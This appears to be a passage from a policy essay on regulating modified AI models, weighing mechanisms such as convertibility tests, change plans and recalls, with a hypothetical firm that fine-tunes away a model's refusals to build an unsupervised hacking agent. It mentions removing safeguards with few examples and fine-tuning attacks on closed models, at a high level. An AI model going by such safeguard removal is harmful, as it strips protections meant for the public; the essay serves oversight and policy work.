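Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes basing the degree of openness on demonstrated safety.

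Britain's test for convertible guns considers whether an ordinary person could convert the gun with household tools. A test for AI models also needs to specify the attacker's skill and resources. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. The test should assume at least a professional team, because such a team can publish its modified model for everyone else to use.

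The framework also recommends comparing a new model with what is already available, because a model that adds nothing new adds little risk. This is sensible for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the previous one, each step can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing, much as aircraft once grew under their old certificates. To catch this, the framework advises developers to review the trend periodically.

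The test's biggest weakness is that it happens once, while the release is permanent, so developers need a generous safety margin. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability. Models would then start to fail the test, and either developers would need safeguards that survive fine-tuning or society would need better defences against the harm.

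This table summarises how well each mechanism fits:

| Mechanism | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Open-weight models | Scaffolding around a hosted model | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by original assumptions | Good | Good if the modifier cooperates | Good | Published assumptions that others can check |
| Approval of the whole altered product | Possible for a few models | Possible for a few known firms | Possible for a few systems | The same tests on the original and modified versions |
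| Documents stating safe changes | Good | Useful mainly as a warning | Good | A standard safety card |
| Continuing duties and recalls | Good | Poor, except for known businesses | Fair, but the software can switch models | Records of suppliers and customers |
| Changes approved in advance | Good | Fair if the modifier cooperates | Fair | Tests of every result |
| Bans on conversion parts | Rarely needed | Limited | Limited | A focus on publishing tools with no legitimate use |
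| Convertibility tests before release | Useful | Essential | Useful | A generous buffer and release in stages |

### One firm's modified model

Suppose Fernhill, an invented security firm with 12 employees, downloads an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters. It fine-tunes the model on 500 million tokens of security code to find and repair flaws in customers' software. The original model refused to write code that exploits a flaw, but Fernhill needs such code to confirm that a flaw is real, so it trains the model not to refuse. It then builds an agent that attacks a copy of the customer's system for up to four days without supervision.

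By the usual approximation, the fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁸ = 3 × 10²⁰ operations. That is less than 1/3,000 of the 10²⁴ in the GovAI example, and the agent adds no training compute. But if regulations cover the base model, Fernhill has duties under the GovAI proposal because it knowingly altered a safeguard. It would probably have those duties even if it had not changed the refusals, because its model is now better at hacking.

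Fernhill starts with the developer's *safe-conditions document*. In it, the developer says it tested the model in sessions of up to an hour, with a person approving each command, and makes no promise about hacking if anyone changes the weights. Fernhill has broken both assumptions, so it can't treat the change as minor.

To show that the *whole altered product* is safe, Fernhill runs the developer's safety tests on the original and modified models. It includes the tests on biological weapons, because Fernhill's training may have weakened safeguards unrelated to software. It also tests the complete agent over several days, because the developer's tests would not show whether the agent stays inside the copied system or what it does if it finds a password for the real one.

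Fernhill wants to retrain the model every month as researchers discover new flaws. A *change plan* would let it do so without a new review each time, as long as it uses the same kind of data and each version passes the tests. If Fernhill later wants the agent to repair customers' live systems, the plan would not cover that change.

The firm's *continuing duties* would be to keep a list of customers, report serious incidents to the regulator and the original developer, and act on any warning about the base model. A *recall* would be simple if the agent ran only on Fernhill's servers, but if customers had their own copies, the firm would have to ask each customer to stop using the agent.

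A *ban on conversion parts* shouldn't affect Fernhill's internal work, which has a legitimate purpose. It might matter if the firm published an adapter that removes the base model's refusals, because anyone could then use it.

Fernhill would not have to run the *convertibility test*, because that is the original developer's job. The test could even save Fernhill money, since Williams and colleagues suggest exempting modifiers if the developer has shown that its model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. But if the test had shown that a small team could turn the model into a dangerous hacking tool, Fernhill might have had to apply for access instead of downloading it.

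### Cost, numbers and speed

Fernhill could spend a large part of its budget on these tests. Williams and colleagues warn that high costs could keep small companies out of the market, or lead them to ignore the rules if they think nobody will catch them. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators should choose the least burdensome of several equally effective tests. To make that possible, researchers would have to record how their tests compare with the alternatives in effectiveness and burden.

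Hacker and Holweg would simplify compliance for small businesses but keep them liable for harm. The exemption for modifiers of low-risk models seems even better, because one test by a large developer could spare thousands of small companies from running their own tests.

The large number of modifiers is a strong argument against registering all of them. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models had over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and over 18,000 by the end of that year. The GovAI questions would exclude most ordinary modifications, but each modifier would have to answer them for itself. A regulator would need to check a sample, as NHTSA does when it buys cars from dealers to test.

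Slowness is a problem mainly for case-by-case approval. IAI's freighter conversion took four years, and several generations of AI models would come and go in that time. Rules that list particular techniques can also go out of date quickly. Sorting modifications by assumptions and approving a change plan should remain useful for longer, since neither depends on how the modifier made the change.

### Modifiers who ignore the law

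Most of these mechanisms assume that the modifier is willing to comply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards, but that highly motivated criminals have both. These criminals might also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so developers of hosted models can't ignore the problem.

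A criminal could make the same changes as Fernhill and skip the registration, the tests and the incident reports. The mechanisms that might still help are those that act on someone else, such as a convertibility test by the developer or a ban that leads a platform to remove a dangerous model. The largest models also need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits who can modify them.

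*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the real vulnerability, because the same fine-tuning attack has worked on closed models that offer fine-tuning as a service. This is a good reason to regulate those services too, but a weaker argument against restricting the most dangerous open releases, because the developer of a hosted model can withdraw an altered version once it discovers the problem.

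The paper's suggested alternatives include keeping logs of training runs and limiting the computing power available to anyone who doesn't keep them. Such limits might stop a well-funded attacker like the one OpenAI simulated, but they would do little to stop someone from removing a model's refusals with ten examples.
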